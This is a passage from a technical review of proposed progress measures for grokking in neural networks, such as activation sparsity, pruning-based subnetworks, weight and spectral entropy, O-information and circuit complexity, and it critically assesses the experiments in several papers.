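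## Activation sparsity and sparse subnetworks

One network may spread its computation over a whole layer, while another with the same weight norm relies on a few neurons and leaves the rest inactive. Several researchers associate grokking with a change from the first state to the second. Activation sparsity, one of Golechha's three alternatives to the norm, is the simplest measure of this change.

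### Counting inactive neurons

Activation sparsity is the fraction of a layer's outputs that fall below a threshold τ, averaged over the training examples:

S = (1/D) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ < τ]

Here D is the number of examples, n is the number of neurons in the layer, and aᵢⱼ is the output of neuron j on example i. The bracket equals 1 if the output is below τ and 0 otherwise. The table gives made-up outputs for a layer of five ReLU neurons and two inputs, with τ = 0.1.

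| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Share below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3/5 |
| Input B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 2/5 |

The sparsity is the average of the last column, 0.5. Only three of the ten outputs are exactly zero, and they come from silent neurons, whose total input was negative. For that example, a silent neuron adds nothing to the next layer, and its incoming weights receive no gradient. If a neuron is silent on every training example, only weight decay acts on those weights, so the neuron usually stays silent.

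The measured sparsity depends heavily on the threshold τ. Lowering τ to 0.01 reduces the sparsity in the table from 0.5 to 0.3. If the layer has no biases, halving its incoming weights halves every output and raises the sparsity at τ = 0.1 to 0.6, although the network's predictions need not change. Counting only exact zeros would avoid this problem in a ReLU network. Golechha does not report which threshold the charts use.

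The formula also suits ReLU better than other kinds of neuron. The recurrent network that Golechha trained on film reviews can produce negative outputs, and the formula as written would count an output of −0.9 as inactive. Even in a ReLU layer, a sparsity of 0.5 could mean that half the neurons never respond, or that every neuron responds to half the examples. Only the first case would suggest that the network needs fewer neurons.

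### Can a plateau serve as a warning?

On MNIST, Golechha found that activation sparsity levelled off just before the network began to generalise, both in the default run, where the weight norm fell, and in the modified run, where the norm rose. This consistency is the measure's main advantage over the norm.

A plateau is much easier to recognise afterwards. Someone who sees a flat curve at step 10,000 can't tell whether it will stay flat for another 1,000 steps or another million. Many quantities also level off once a network has fitted its training data, because the gradient becomes small. The plateau may therefore indicate only that memorisation has finished, which training accuracy already shows.

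A forecast would need a rule for how flat the curve must be and for how long, as well as control runs in which the network never generalises. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) suggests a suitable control, since it randomises a varying share of the labels in a large image data set to test whether sparsity in transformers depends on meaningful labels. Golechha does not report a similar run with 1,000 randomly labelled digits. A network trained on those could only memorise them, so a plateau in its sparsity would be a false alarm.

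A replication makes the plateau look less dependable. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained nearly the same MNIST network for ten million steps, with and without weight decay. Without it, sparsity generally kept rising through memorisation and generalisation, with a slight dip or bend around the point of highest test accuracy. Their extension of this work, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), places the bend just before that point. Either way, the bend comes too late to predict that the network will start to generalise. Prakash and Martin also doubt that it helps predict what happens next, since a similar bend appeared with weight decay, when test accuracy stayed high, and without it, when test accuracy later collapsed.

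Their run without weight decay gives the measure some support. The weight norm rose throughout, which should have pushed outputs above a fixed threshold and so reduced sparsity. Sparsity rose instead, so the increase is unlikely to be a by-product of shrinking weights.

### Modular addition and the Ising model

Sparsity changes differently on modular addition. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a network with 256 hidden ReLU neurons on half the pairs for addition modulo 53, with λ = 1. The share of inactive neurons fell quickly during memorisation, reached a minimum and then rose. With stronger weight decay, the minimum came earlier and the delay before generalisation was shorter.

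Salah and Yevick suggest using this pattern to forecast grokking. However, weight decay affects both the minimum and the delay, so the two would move together even if sparsity had no influence on generalisation. A useful forecast would have to work across runs with the same λ. The paper is also inconsistent. Its abstract and conclusion state that the number of inactive neurons falls as the network generalises, but then the minimum would come after test accuracy has started to rise, too late to forecast grokking.

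The same experiment also gave a better early sign. The network represents each number by a learned vector, its embedding, and Salah and Yevick compared the directions of all pairs of embeddings. Around epoch 300, when training accuracy reached its maximum, diagonal stripes began to appear in the table of similarities, meaning that the similarity between two numbers' embeddings depended on the difference between the numbers. Test accuracy began to rise at about epoch 450. When they froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the network did not grok, so learning the embeddings matters here. But they identified the stripes by eye, and we expect this pattern only in tasks with a similar periodic structure.

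In the other 2025 study, *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick trained a network to sort 8-by-8 grids of spins into four energy bands. Each spin in the Ising model is +1 or −1, and a grid's energy is lower when more neighbouring spins agree. The network had four hidden layers of 48 ReLU neurons and starting weights seven times the default size. Test accuracy stayed near 55% for a long time and then rose to about 83%.

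Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, as the network generalised, many neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero. Hutchison and Yevick's supporting chart shows the share of weights smaller than 0.01, not the share of inactive neurons, so it isn't directly comparable with activation sparsity. The share of small weights rose most in the deepest layers and changed little afterwards.

In a comparison run with default starting weights and no weight decay, sparsity stayed flat and there was no grokking. This run changed two settings from the grokking setup, which used large starting weights and weight decay. Removing only the weight decay kept test accuracy at 55%, and changing only the starting weights removed the delay. So "no grokking" could mean that the comparison network never generalised or that it generalised promptly. If it generalised promptly, the run would be evidence that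 generalisation doesn't require growing sparsity.

When Hutchison and Yevick used a dropout rate above about 5%, training and test accuracy rose together, while the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant. A network can therefore generalise on this task without becoming sparser. Sparsification may still be how a network gets out of a memorising solution.

Networks can also grok without ReLU's exact zeros. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares ReLU with tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, neither of which outputs exactly zero over a range of inputs. With one group of settings, all five GELU networks grokked, about four times as fast as the ReLU networks. With another, none of the GELU networks grokked, while two of five ReLU networks and three of five tanh networks did. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), networks whose neurons square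 their input grokked 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner than ReLU and GELU networks. Grokking might still require some neurons to have outputs close to zero, since smooth neurons can have these too.

### Six neurons out of a thousand

A neuron can be active without affecting the network's predictions. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, therefore measured how many neurons a network needs to keep its predictions. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples of sparse parity, with three relevant inputs out of 40.

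To find the active subnetwork, hidden neurons are ranked by the size of their incoming weights and removed from the smallest upwards. The active subnetwork is the smallest remaining group of neurons that still gives the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen set. The number of neurons in it is called the effective sparsity, so a lower value means a sparser network.

This number does not change if we rescale all the weights together, because neither the ranking nor the sign of the output changes. It can change if we double one neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight, which leaves the output the same but moves the neuron up the ranking.

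Effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Merrill and colleagues point out that eight neurons can compute the parity of three bits if each recognises one of the 2³ combinations, and they give another construction with six. They speculate that the networks learned versions of these. A four-neuron solution exists, but the networks did not learn it.

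Merrill and colleagues compared the final subnetwork's predictions on test examples with the full network's throughout training to see when the subnetwork took over. Their agreement increased as test accuracy rose, while the remaining neurons' predictions matched the full network's less well. The average norm of the subnetwork's neurons was similar to that of the others until slightly before the transition. It then grew rapidly while the other neurons slowly shrank, so the total norm can fall even as the subnetwork's weights grow.

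Effective sparsity is practical to compute because it needs only training data, but it changes too late to give a warning. The selected neurons begin to grow slightly earlier, but identifying them requires the finished network. Merrill and colleagues believe this growth causes the takeover, though they did not test this by holding those neurons' weights fixed. They attribute the sparsification to weight decay.

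The dense network that comes first may do more than memorise. In a separate experiment on modular addition, a transformer's test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs (a, b) for which (b, a) was in the training set. Merrill and colleagues infer that the model had already learned that the order of the numbers does not matter. On division, where order does matter, test accuracy stayed near zero.

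Such an extreme takeover probably depends on the task, since only three of the 40 inputs determine the label. Salah and Yevick found that their trained modular-addition network kept nearly all its test accuracy when they switched off up to 20% of its units at random. If the network relied on only six neurons, all six would stay on only about a quarter of the time at that rate (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The solution to modular addition therefore seems to be spread over more neurons, with some redundancy.

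### Grokking tickets

A small subnetwork might merely be what remains after generalisation. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested whether having the right subnetwork from the start shortens the delay. They followed a procedure from earlier work on "lottery tickets", which are subnetworks that train well on their own:

1. Train a full network until it generalises.
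2. Remove the weights with the smallest absolute values, 60% of them by default.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their original starting values.
4. Train this subnetwork, the "grokked ticket", from the beginning.

The main experiment used addition modulo 67, with 40% of the pairs for training, 48 hidden neurons and λ = 1. In the ticket, training and test accuracy rose almost together, whereas the full network generalised late. Tickets also generalised sooner on other modular operations, sparse parity, polynomial regression and MNIST.

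Minegishi and colleagues measure the delay as the time to generalise divided by the time to memorise. This ratio was lowest when they removed 70% of the weights. Heavier pruning also slowed memorisation, which by itself lowers the ratio, but the pruned networks still reached high test accuracy sooner. With 90% of the weights removed, the network no longer generalised.

To separate the ticket's structure from its norm, they multiplied a full network's starting weights by

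r = ‖W₀ ⊙ m‖ / ‖W₀‖

where m is a mask with a 1 for each weight that the ticket keeps and a 0 for each weight it loses, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The full network then starts with the same norm as the ticket. They made one such network for the L2 norm and another for the L1 norm, and both generalised much later than the ticket.

They conclude that the norm does not explain the shorter delay, but the experiment supports this only for the starting norm. The clamp experiments showed that training soon undoes a low starting norm, so matching starting norms is a weak test. A stronger test would clamp a ticket and a full network to the same norm throughout training and compare their delays.

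The control for sparsity is more convincing. Minegishi and colleagues removed the same share of weights before training, either at random or with one of three established methods (GraSP, SNIP and SynFlow). All these networks performed worse than the full network, so performance depends on which weights remain, not just how many.

The ticket's advantage comes from information that the first network learned. Tickets taken before epoch 25,000 did not fully generalise, and their accuracy tracked the full network's at the time. Tickets taken later generalised fully and with less delay. The mask also showed the periodic patterns that networks use for modular addition. A ticket is therefore a partial copy of the solution, and obtaining one that generalises fully requires training the full network until it groks.

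Minegishi and colleagues also built a progress measure from the pruning mask. They computed which weights pruning would keep at two points 2,000 epochs apart, then took the Jaccard distance between the two sets. This is 1 minus the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each set contains four weights and they share two, the distance is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Rescaling all the weights uniformly does not change the distance. It peaked between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was changing fastest, so it follows the transition but does not predict it.

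Another experiment froze all the weights of a network that had memorised its training data. The edge-popup method then used the training loss to learn a score for each weight and kept only the weights with the highest scores. The table shows mean test accuracy.

| Method | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
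| Removing weights only | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Removing some of a memorising network's weights, without adjusting the rest, was enough to make it mostly generalise, so the network already contained a good solution. However, removing weights also lowers the norm, so this experiment does not fully separate the effect of sparsity from that of the norm either.

A lottery ticket with 81% of its weights removed generalised fully without weight decay (λ = 0), although weight decay had been required to find that structure when training the full network. This is the clearest evidence that structure can replace pressure on the weight norm.

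## Entropy of the weights and of the representations

The pruning experiments suggest that a network relies on fewer of its weights once it generalises. If so, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread should detect the change without pruning. Entropy is the standard measure of spread, and researchers have applied it to the weights, the vectors a layer computes, and groups of neurons.

### Absolute weight entropy

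Another of the measures that Golechha proposed as alternatives to the norm is absolute weight entropy:

H(W) = −Σ |w| ln |w|

The sum runs over all the weights in a layer. Shannon's entropy has the same form but applies to probabilities, which add up to 1. Golechha acknowledges that weights don't, but treats |w| as the strength of a connection between two neurons. H should then be lower when a few connections dominate.

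On MNIST, H stayed level while the network overfitted, then dropped sharply as the network generalised. This happened both in the default run, where the norm fell, and in the modified run, where the norm rose. H therefore appears to track generalisation even when the norm does not.

Golechha's explanation is that training enlarges a few important weights, which then contribute more to H, and shrinks the many unimportant ones, which then contribute less. The claim about large weights is wrong, because −x ln x peaks at x = 1/e (about 0.37), then falls, and is negative above x = 1.

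| Size of the weight | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to H | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |

Golechha reasons that |w| log |w| increases with |w|, which is true only when |w| is above 1/e. Because H has a minus sign, it falls as a weight grows above 1/e and rises as a weight grows towards 1/e from below.

### A starting scale near the maximum

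The calculations in this part do not appear in Golechha's paper. If we multiply every weight in a layer by c, then

H(cW) = c·H(W) − c ln c · Σ|w|

So H depends on the overall size of the weights, which is what the norm already measures. How H responds to a change in size depends on the starting weights. Golechha gives a formula for n weights spread evenly between −a and a:

H ≈ n·(a/4 − (a/2) ln a)

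The middle layer of the MNIST network has 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights. PyTorch's default for this layer is a = 1/√200, or 0.071, and the initialisation scale of 8 raises it to 0.566.

| Scale relative to the start of training | a | H |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 (PyTorch's default) | 0.071 | 4,450 |
| 1/2 | 0.283 | 9,970 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 12,100 |
| 2 | 1.131 | 8,520 |
| 4 | 2.263 | −14,300 |

H is highest at a = 1/√e, or 0.607, which corresponds to an initialisation scale of about 8.6. Golechha's networks started at a scale of 8, close to this maximum, so any large change of scale, up or down, lowers H. This alone could explain why H fell in both runs.

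It could also explain why H seemed to fall only once the model generalised. Near its maximum, H changes little when the weights shrink slightly, and shrinking them all by 10% lowers it by about 1%. In the default run, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 10% in the first 10,000 steps and by 63% in 100,000. H would fall from 12,100 to 11,970 by step 10,000 and to about 8,600 by the end. On a logarithmic time axis like Golechha's, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sharp drop, even though the calculation involves no learning.

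Whether H rises or falls also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit for the weights. If the layer's weights doubled during the modified run, H would fall from 12,100 to 8,520. If we divided all the weights by eight before computing H, the same doubling would raise it from 4,450 to about 6,950.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because Golechha does not state which layer the charts show. The middle layer is the best match, since the axis labels run from 9,000 to 12,000 in the default run and from 8,000 to 12,000 in the modified one. By the same formula, the first layer would start at about 39,300 and the last at about 600.

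Uniform growth also can't fully explain the modified run. The total norm rose about fourfold, and if the middle layer had grown by that much, H would have become strongly negative, which the chart does not show. An H of 8,000 corresponds to a layer that has roughly doubled in norm. Most of the growth in the total norm must therefore have been in other layers, probably the first, where weights attached to always-black pixels could grow freely.

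Golechha's dropout run gives H some support. The total norm stayed within a narrow range, but the labels on the H axis still ran from 9,000 to 12,000, so something other than the total norm must have lowered H. The weights may have become more concentrated, as Golechha predicts, or the middle layer may have shrunk while another grew. Publishing the norm of each layer would settle this.

Prakash and Martin repeated the measurement in their MNIST runs, which started at the same scale, and found that H tracked the first stages of training. But they report that H also "decreases sharply" when test accuracy later collapses in their long run without weight decay. A fall in H therefore doesn't mean that a network is generalising. The norm kept rising throughout that run, so the scaling identity could explain the late fall.

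### Normalising before taking the entropy

We can remove the dependence on scale by turning the weights into proportions first. With S = Σ|w| and p = |w|/S, the ordinary entropy is

−Σ p ln p = H(W)/S + ln S

For the 40,000 evenly spread weights, this is 10.40 at any scale, close to the maximum of ln 40,000, or 10.60. Setting half of the weights to zero at random lowers it by ln 2, or 0.69, however much the remaining weights grow. This version would fall as the weights became more concentrated and stay the same if they all grew uniformly, but Golechha does not report it.

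Other researchers use a matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of the simple patterns that make it up. They normalise these values and compute their entropy. The exponential of the entropy is the effective rank, roughly the number of patterns that matter. Two equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 2. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* normalises by dividing each singular value by the sum of them all, while *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) squares the values before normalising. For singular values of 3 and 1, the first method gives an effective rank of 1.75 and the second gives 1.38, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable.

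With either method, the effective rank gives no early warning of generalisation, because the weight matrices appear to compress only afterwards. In the networks without attention in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, the effective rank of the first layer grew throughout memorisation and the rise in test accuracy. It started to fall only when test accuracy reached 95%, and then kept falling. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* defines a separate compression time, the point after generalisation at which the effective rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall.

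### Spectral entropy of the representations

A network may reorganise what it computes before its weight matrices become simpler. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), who also proposed the norm-separation law, therefore measured the entropy of representations in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. A representation is the vector that the network computes for an input just before its output layer.

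If we plot each representation as a point, the cloud of points may be equally wide in every direction or stretched along a few. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, λ₁ to λ_d, measure the variance along d perpendicular directions. (They have nothing to do with weight decay.) The normalised spectral entropy is

H̃ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d, where pₖ = λₖ / Σλⱼ

Two eigenvalues of 1 and 1 have shares of one half each, so H̃ = 1. Eigenvalues of 9 and 1 have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which give an H̃ of about 0.47, and eigenvalues of 99 and 1 give about 0.08. Multiplying all the representations by a constant multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor and leaves H̃ unchanged, so H̃ does not have the scaling problem of absolute weight entropy.

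Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Every 200 steps they computed H̃ from the representations of 512 training examples. Across ten random seeds, the networks fitted the training data within about 500 steps and reached 99% test accuracy after 14,360 steps on average. H̃ declined steadily from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at generalisation.

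Each representation has 128 entries, so an H̃ of 0.78 is equivalent to about 44 equally important directions and 0.609 to about 19. Test examples gave nearly the same values as training examples. In these runs, the weight norm rose and then levelled off, so the falling entropy was not a by-product of shrinking weights.

### The threshold and the lead time

In Truong and colleagues' own results, some networks generalised before H̃ fell to 0.609, although the paper proposes this value as a critical threshold that H̃ crosses before every network generalises. The threshold is the average of H̃ at the step where the networks generalised, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since H̃ was falling, a network that generalised at 0.654 had not yet crossed 0.609. In a further experiment with five seeds, three networks were still above the threshold when they generalised.

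They also report that the entropy collapse came before generalisation in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. They measure this lead from when H̃ has fallen by more than 0.05 over five successive measurements (1,000 steps), rather than from when it crosses the threshold. The lead ends when test accuracy reaches 99%, so part of it may fall after accuracy has begun to rise.

The averages at generalisation were similar on other modular tasks, at 0.605 for addition (in a separate set of five runs) and 0.589 for both multiplication and subtraction. Those last two tasks also have the same mean time to generalise, 21,560 steps. That would be a surprising coincidence for two sets of five runs, so the logs are worth checking. On composing permutations of five objects, the average was 0.655, and the rule for detecting a collapse gave advance warning in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues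 attribute the misses to the short delay on this task, about 4,400 steps, which left little time for the rule to work.

### Forecasting the remaining time

From the addition runs, they fitted a formula for the number of steps left:

steps left ≈ 245,000 · (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65

The formula gives about 4,700 remaining steps at H̃ = 0.70. It accounts for 54% of the variation in the remaining time, and Truong and colleagues recommend a margin of 6,000 steps either way.

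The reported average error of 4.1% is for forecasts made just before the network generalises. At the last measurement before that point, at most 200 steps remain, so predicting that the network will generalise immediately would be wrong by about 1.4% of the average run. The reported advance warning of 12,370 steps is also generous, because it is counted from the first forecast within 20% of the true time, and nobody could know during the run that this forecast was accurate.

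In a comparison of predictors, a version of this fit using the distance from the threshold explained 51% of the variation, compared with 7% for the weight norm. This is good evidence that H̃ is more informative than the norm in these runs. However, the comparison leaves out the number of steps already completed, and because H̃ falls steadily, it may partly reflect how long training has run. A rough calculation from the five runs whose times Truong and colleagues list individually suggests that the step count could explain about a quarter of the variation. H̃ therefore probably adds information beyond the step count, though less than the comparison with the norm implies.

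### Mixing the representations

To test whether the falling entropy causes generalisation, Truong and colleagues tried to keep the representations from concentrating in a few directions. During training, they combined 90% of each representation with 10% of the next example's, and averaged the loss from the mixed and unmixed versions.

In a third condition, they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the untouched runs.

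| Condition | Runs that generalised | Mean steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 | – |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 | about 5,000 |
| Mixing with matched norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 | about 8,300 |

The 30-run condition gives much stronger statistical evidence of a delay than mixing without rescaling, where the delay was only just significant (p = 0.044). It shows that mixing can delay generalisation without changing the weight norm. Truong and colleagues conclude that entropy is the primary driver of the delay, but this does not follow, because mixing may cause the delay in some other way.

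Mixing does not directly raise the entropy. If the order of the examples is random, the covariance matrix of the mixed representations is on average 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the original. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so H̃ stays the same. Mixing does immediately change the training signal, because the network has to give the right answer from a vector that contains part of an unrelated example. This may slow learning in general, and that delay would then cause the slower fall in entropy.

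The experiment also lacks a condition that rescales the weights without mixing, so we can't tell whether the rescaling itself slowed training. The delay was about 3,200 steps longer with rescaling than without it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may have side effects on the gradients and AdamW, and they call their evidence "interventional" rather than causal.

The mixing runs also cast doubt on whether a network has to cross the threshold. Truong and colleagues report that mixing kept H̃ from falling below 0.609, yet all ten networks eventually generalised.

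### An entropy collapse without generalisation

Truong and colleagues also trained a network without attention on arithmetic modulo 41. It memorised the training data within 500 steps, and H̃ then fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold. But test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task generalised after 1,600 steps.

This is a serious false alarm, since entropy fell further in the network that never generalised. It also undermines the advice of Truong and colleagues to stop a run if H̃ stays well above the threshold for 30,000 steps. They report that this rule identified all their networks without attention that failed to generalise, but it would not have stopped the run described here.

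They suggest that the architecture explains the failure, because attention makes it easier to learn the periodic patterns that solve modular arithmetic. But Notsawo and colleagues, and Salah and Yevick, trained networks without attention that did grok modular addition. The training settings are therefore a more likely explanation than a general limit of the architecture.

The directions in which the representations concentrate distinguish the two cases better. Truong and colleagues measured how closely the ten strongest directions matched sine and cosine waves of the correct answer. In five transformers, this match improved as H̃ fell, with an average correlation of −0.82 between the two before generalisation. In the failed network, the match stayed close to zero. H̃ can therefore show that a representation is becoming simpler, but not whether the simpler representation is useful. Establishing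 that requires some knowledge of the solution, which a general measure should not need.

H̃ fell by about another 6% after the transformers generalised and before training ended. The value of 0.609 is therefore a point on a continuing decline, with no visible change in the entropy at that value.

No one appears to have independently replicated these results yet. The five-seed experiment came from the same team, which has published its code and asks others to test the findings.

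### O-information

Spectral entropy measures how spread out the representations are, but not how the neurons divide the information between them. Several neurons may carry the same information (redundancy), or they may carry information that is available only from the neurons together (synergy). Riedl and Rosas (2026) write in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that redundancy makes a system robust because each part can stand in for another, whereas synergy stores more information with the same number of parts but can fail when one of them does.

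O-information measures the balance between the two. For n variables Z₁ to Zₙ,

Ω = (n − 2)·H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)]

Here H is ordinary Shannon entropy. A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative one means that synergy does.

Three copies of a random bit illustrate redundancy. Each copy, and any group of copies, has an entropy of 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3·(1 − 1) = 1. An example of synergy is two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ. Any one bit reveals nothing about any other, but any two determine the third. The whole group has an entropy of 2 bits, as does each pair, so Ω = 2 + 3·(1 − 2) = −1. Ω is always zero for two variables, so we need at least three.

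Ω is only a net balance, so a value near zero can mean little of either kind of information or a lot of both. Riedl and Rosas note that a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more variables, which is why researchers use summaries such as Ω.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, applied O-information (Ω) to a network with one hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, with five random seeds. Computing Ω for every possible group of neurons would be impossible, so they sorted the neurons into ten clusters with similar outputs and searched all of the roughly one thousand combinations of clusters. They took the lowest Ω as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

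With weak weight decay (λ = 0.1), they distinguished five phases:

1. Synergy is low and redundancy is high, which they interpret as neurons learning simple patterns separately.
2. Synergy rises quickly while redundancy falls, and test loss peaks.
3. Both fall.
4. Both rise quickly.
5. Synergy falls, redundancy rises, and test accuracy improves.

With λ = 2, the network skipped the third and fourth phases and generalised soon after a larger peak in synergy. A network with no weight decay and initial weights eight times the usual size also went directly from rising synergy to generalisation. Its norm was fixed, so changes in the norm can't explain the pattern in that run.

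### Does an early synergy peak predict grokking?

Clauw and colleagues suggest that a small peak in synergy early in training predicts grokking. This would be useful because, with weak weight decay, the peak comes well before test accuracy improves. They also found less synergy in runs that did not grok, with λ = 10 and λ = 50.

These are poor controls, however. With the learning rate of 0.03 that was used, AdamW's usual weight decay removes 30% of each weight per step at λ = 10, and at λ = 50 it halves each weight and reverses its sign, so these networks can hardly learn anything. To be useful, the early peak would have to distinguish a network that will generalise from one that memorises its training data and never generalises.

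The runs that varied the scale of the starting weights are more relevant. Synergy dropped quickly and never recovered when that scale was standard or too large. Clauw and colleagues give the larger scale as 5 in the text but 50 in the chart. They acknowledge that the prediction needs more models and statistical tests.

The way Clauw and colleagues estimated entropy also limits what their measure can detect. They used a Gaussian copula, which converts each variable to a bell-shaped distribution based on the ranking of its values and then treats the variables as jointly normal. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs, which is an advantage over absolute weight entropy. But when variables are jointly normal, Ω depends only on the correlations between pairs. The method can find some kinds of synergy, such as when one variable is the sum of two others, but it would miss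 a pattern like that of the three bits above, where every pair is unrelated. This weakens their claim that the measure captures interactions that pairwise measures cannot.

They also tested whether the synergistic neurons help the network generalise. They identified the group with the most synergy during the second phase and trained those neurons alone, with all the others set to zero. At λ = 2, this smaller network grokked in fewer epochs than the full one, similar to the result for grokking tickets. But the neurons outside the group did not perform much worse when trained alone. Clauw and colleagues therefore call the evidence preliminary and suggest that better clustering might separate the two groups more clearly.

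Other researchers have discussed these results but do not appear to have repeated them. Chou and colleagues accept that O-information identifies phases that match the loss curves, but object that there is no accompanying theory of why generalisation is delayed. Riedl and Rosas still list a change in the sign of O-information at grokking as a hypothesis to test.

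## Circuit complexity: three ways to measure it

Entropy describes how widely a network spreads its weights or representations, but a network can use many neurons and still compute something simple. Several researchers have tried to measure the computation's complexity more directly by deleting some of the weights, counting the bends in the network's output near each data point, or compressing a copy of the network as far as its training loss allows.

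### Deleting a tenth of the weights

Golechha's remaining alternative to the norm is approximate local circuit complexity, which tests how much a network's output depends on a random 10% of its weights. Let P be the network's output probabilities and P′ the probabilities it gives once those weights are zero. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart:

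C = Σᵢ Σ_y P(y|xᵢ) · ln[P(y|xᵢ) / P′(y|xᵢ)]

The first sum runs over the examples xᵢ and the second over the possible answers y.

Golechha argues that a network with stable internal representations should lose little when a few weights are removed, so a low C should go with good generalisation. On MNIST, Golechha reports that C behaved this way in the default run, where the norm fell, and presents it as a meaningful measure in the modified run too, where the norm rose. The evidence is again a pair of curves, one for each run, with axis labels from 0 to 15. Golechha does not report when C starts to fall, so we can't tell whether it changes before test accuracy does.

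Some details of the calculation are also missing. C depends on which weights the random draw removes, but Golechha doesn't give the number of draws, and the amount removed is given as 10% of a layer in one place and 10% of the model in another. Because C is a sum, not an average, doubling the number of examples roughly doubles it.

The name is also misleading, because C measures robustness. Suppose we copy every neuron in a hidden layer and halve all the outgoing weights. The network computes the same function with twice as many neurons. Deleting outgoing weights at random now disturbs the output with half the variance, so the larger network gets the lower "complexity". C also differs from circuit efficiency, which compares the size of the logits with the norm needed to produce them.

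### The effect of confidence

C also depends on the network's confidence. The table gives an example that is not from Golechha's paper. With two possible answers, the probabilities depend only on the margin, which is the correct logit minus the other. In each row, deleting weights reduces the margin by 25%.

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability of correct answer before | After | KL divergence |
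|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 59.9% | 57.4% | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 3 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 0.0125 |
| 12 | 9 | 99.9994% | 99.988% | 0.0001 |

The rows could describe one network with its logits multiplied by 1, 10 and 30. The deletion does the same proportional damage each time and never changes the prediction, yet the divergence rises tenfold and then falls by a factor of more than a hundred. Under cross-entropy, the logits keep growing after a network has memorised its training data. C can therefore fall during memorisation even if the network does not become more robust.

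The exception is an example whose answer flips. If its margin goes from 12 to −3, it contributes about 3 to C, as much as 30,000 examples like the one in the last row. In a very confident network, C mostly reflects the few examples whose answers the deletion flips.

This problem may be smaller in Golechha's own runs, which probably used squared error, because that loss keeps the outputs on the training images close to 0 and 1. But softmax turns even a perfect set of such outputs into a probability of only 23% for the correct digit, so a network that fits every image still appears very uncertain when measured by C. Counting how many predictions change after the deletion would avoid both problems.

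### What the dropout run adds

Golechha's strongest support for C is the dropout run, in which the delay before generalisation disappeared. A network trained with dropout learns to answer correctly with parts of it missing, and C measures nearly the same ability. If this ability helps a network to generalise, training for it directly should shorten the delay.

The run can't show that C is the reason, however, because dropout also makes individual examples harder to memorise and adds noise to every gradient. Either effect could remove the delay independently of C. Golechha used a single dropout rate and did not compare the values of C with those in the runs without dropout.

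The effect of dropout itself is better supported, because Hutchison and Yevick also saw it in their Ising model experiments, where a rate of only 4% sped up generalisation. They did not compute C. A better test of C would apply other interventions that shorten the delay, such as stronger weight decay or ⊥Grad, and check whether C falls early in all of them. Prakash and Martin did follow C over a much longer run, into the late collapse of test accuracy.

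### Counting bends near a data point

The second approach uses the geometry of ReLU networks. Each ReLU neuron has a boundary where its total input, w·x + b, crosses zero and the neuron switches on or off. Wherever no neuron switches, the whole network reduces to a single linear function. For example,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

has two neurons, with boundaries at x = 0 and x = 1. The output is flat up to 0, rises until 1 and then falls, which makes three linear pieces. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines that cut the plane into cells. An MNIST network has 784 inputs, but the principle is the same.

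Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, propose the density of these linear regions around a data point as a progress measure, which they call local complexity. Counting the regions themselves is impractical in so many dimensions, so they count the boundaries that pass close to the point:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to each other and take a step of 0.005 from the data point both ways along each, which gives 50 nearby points.
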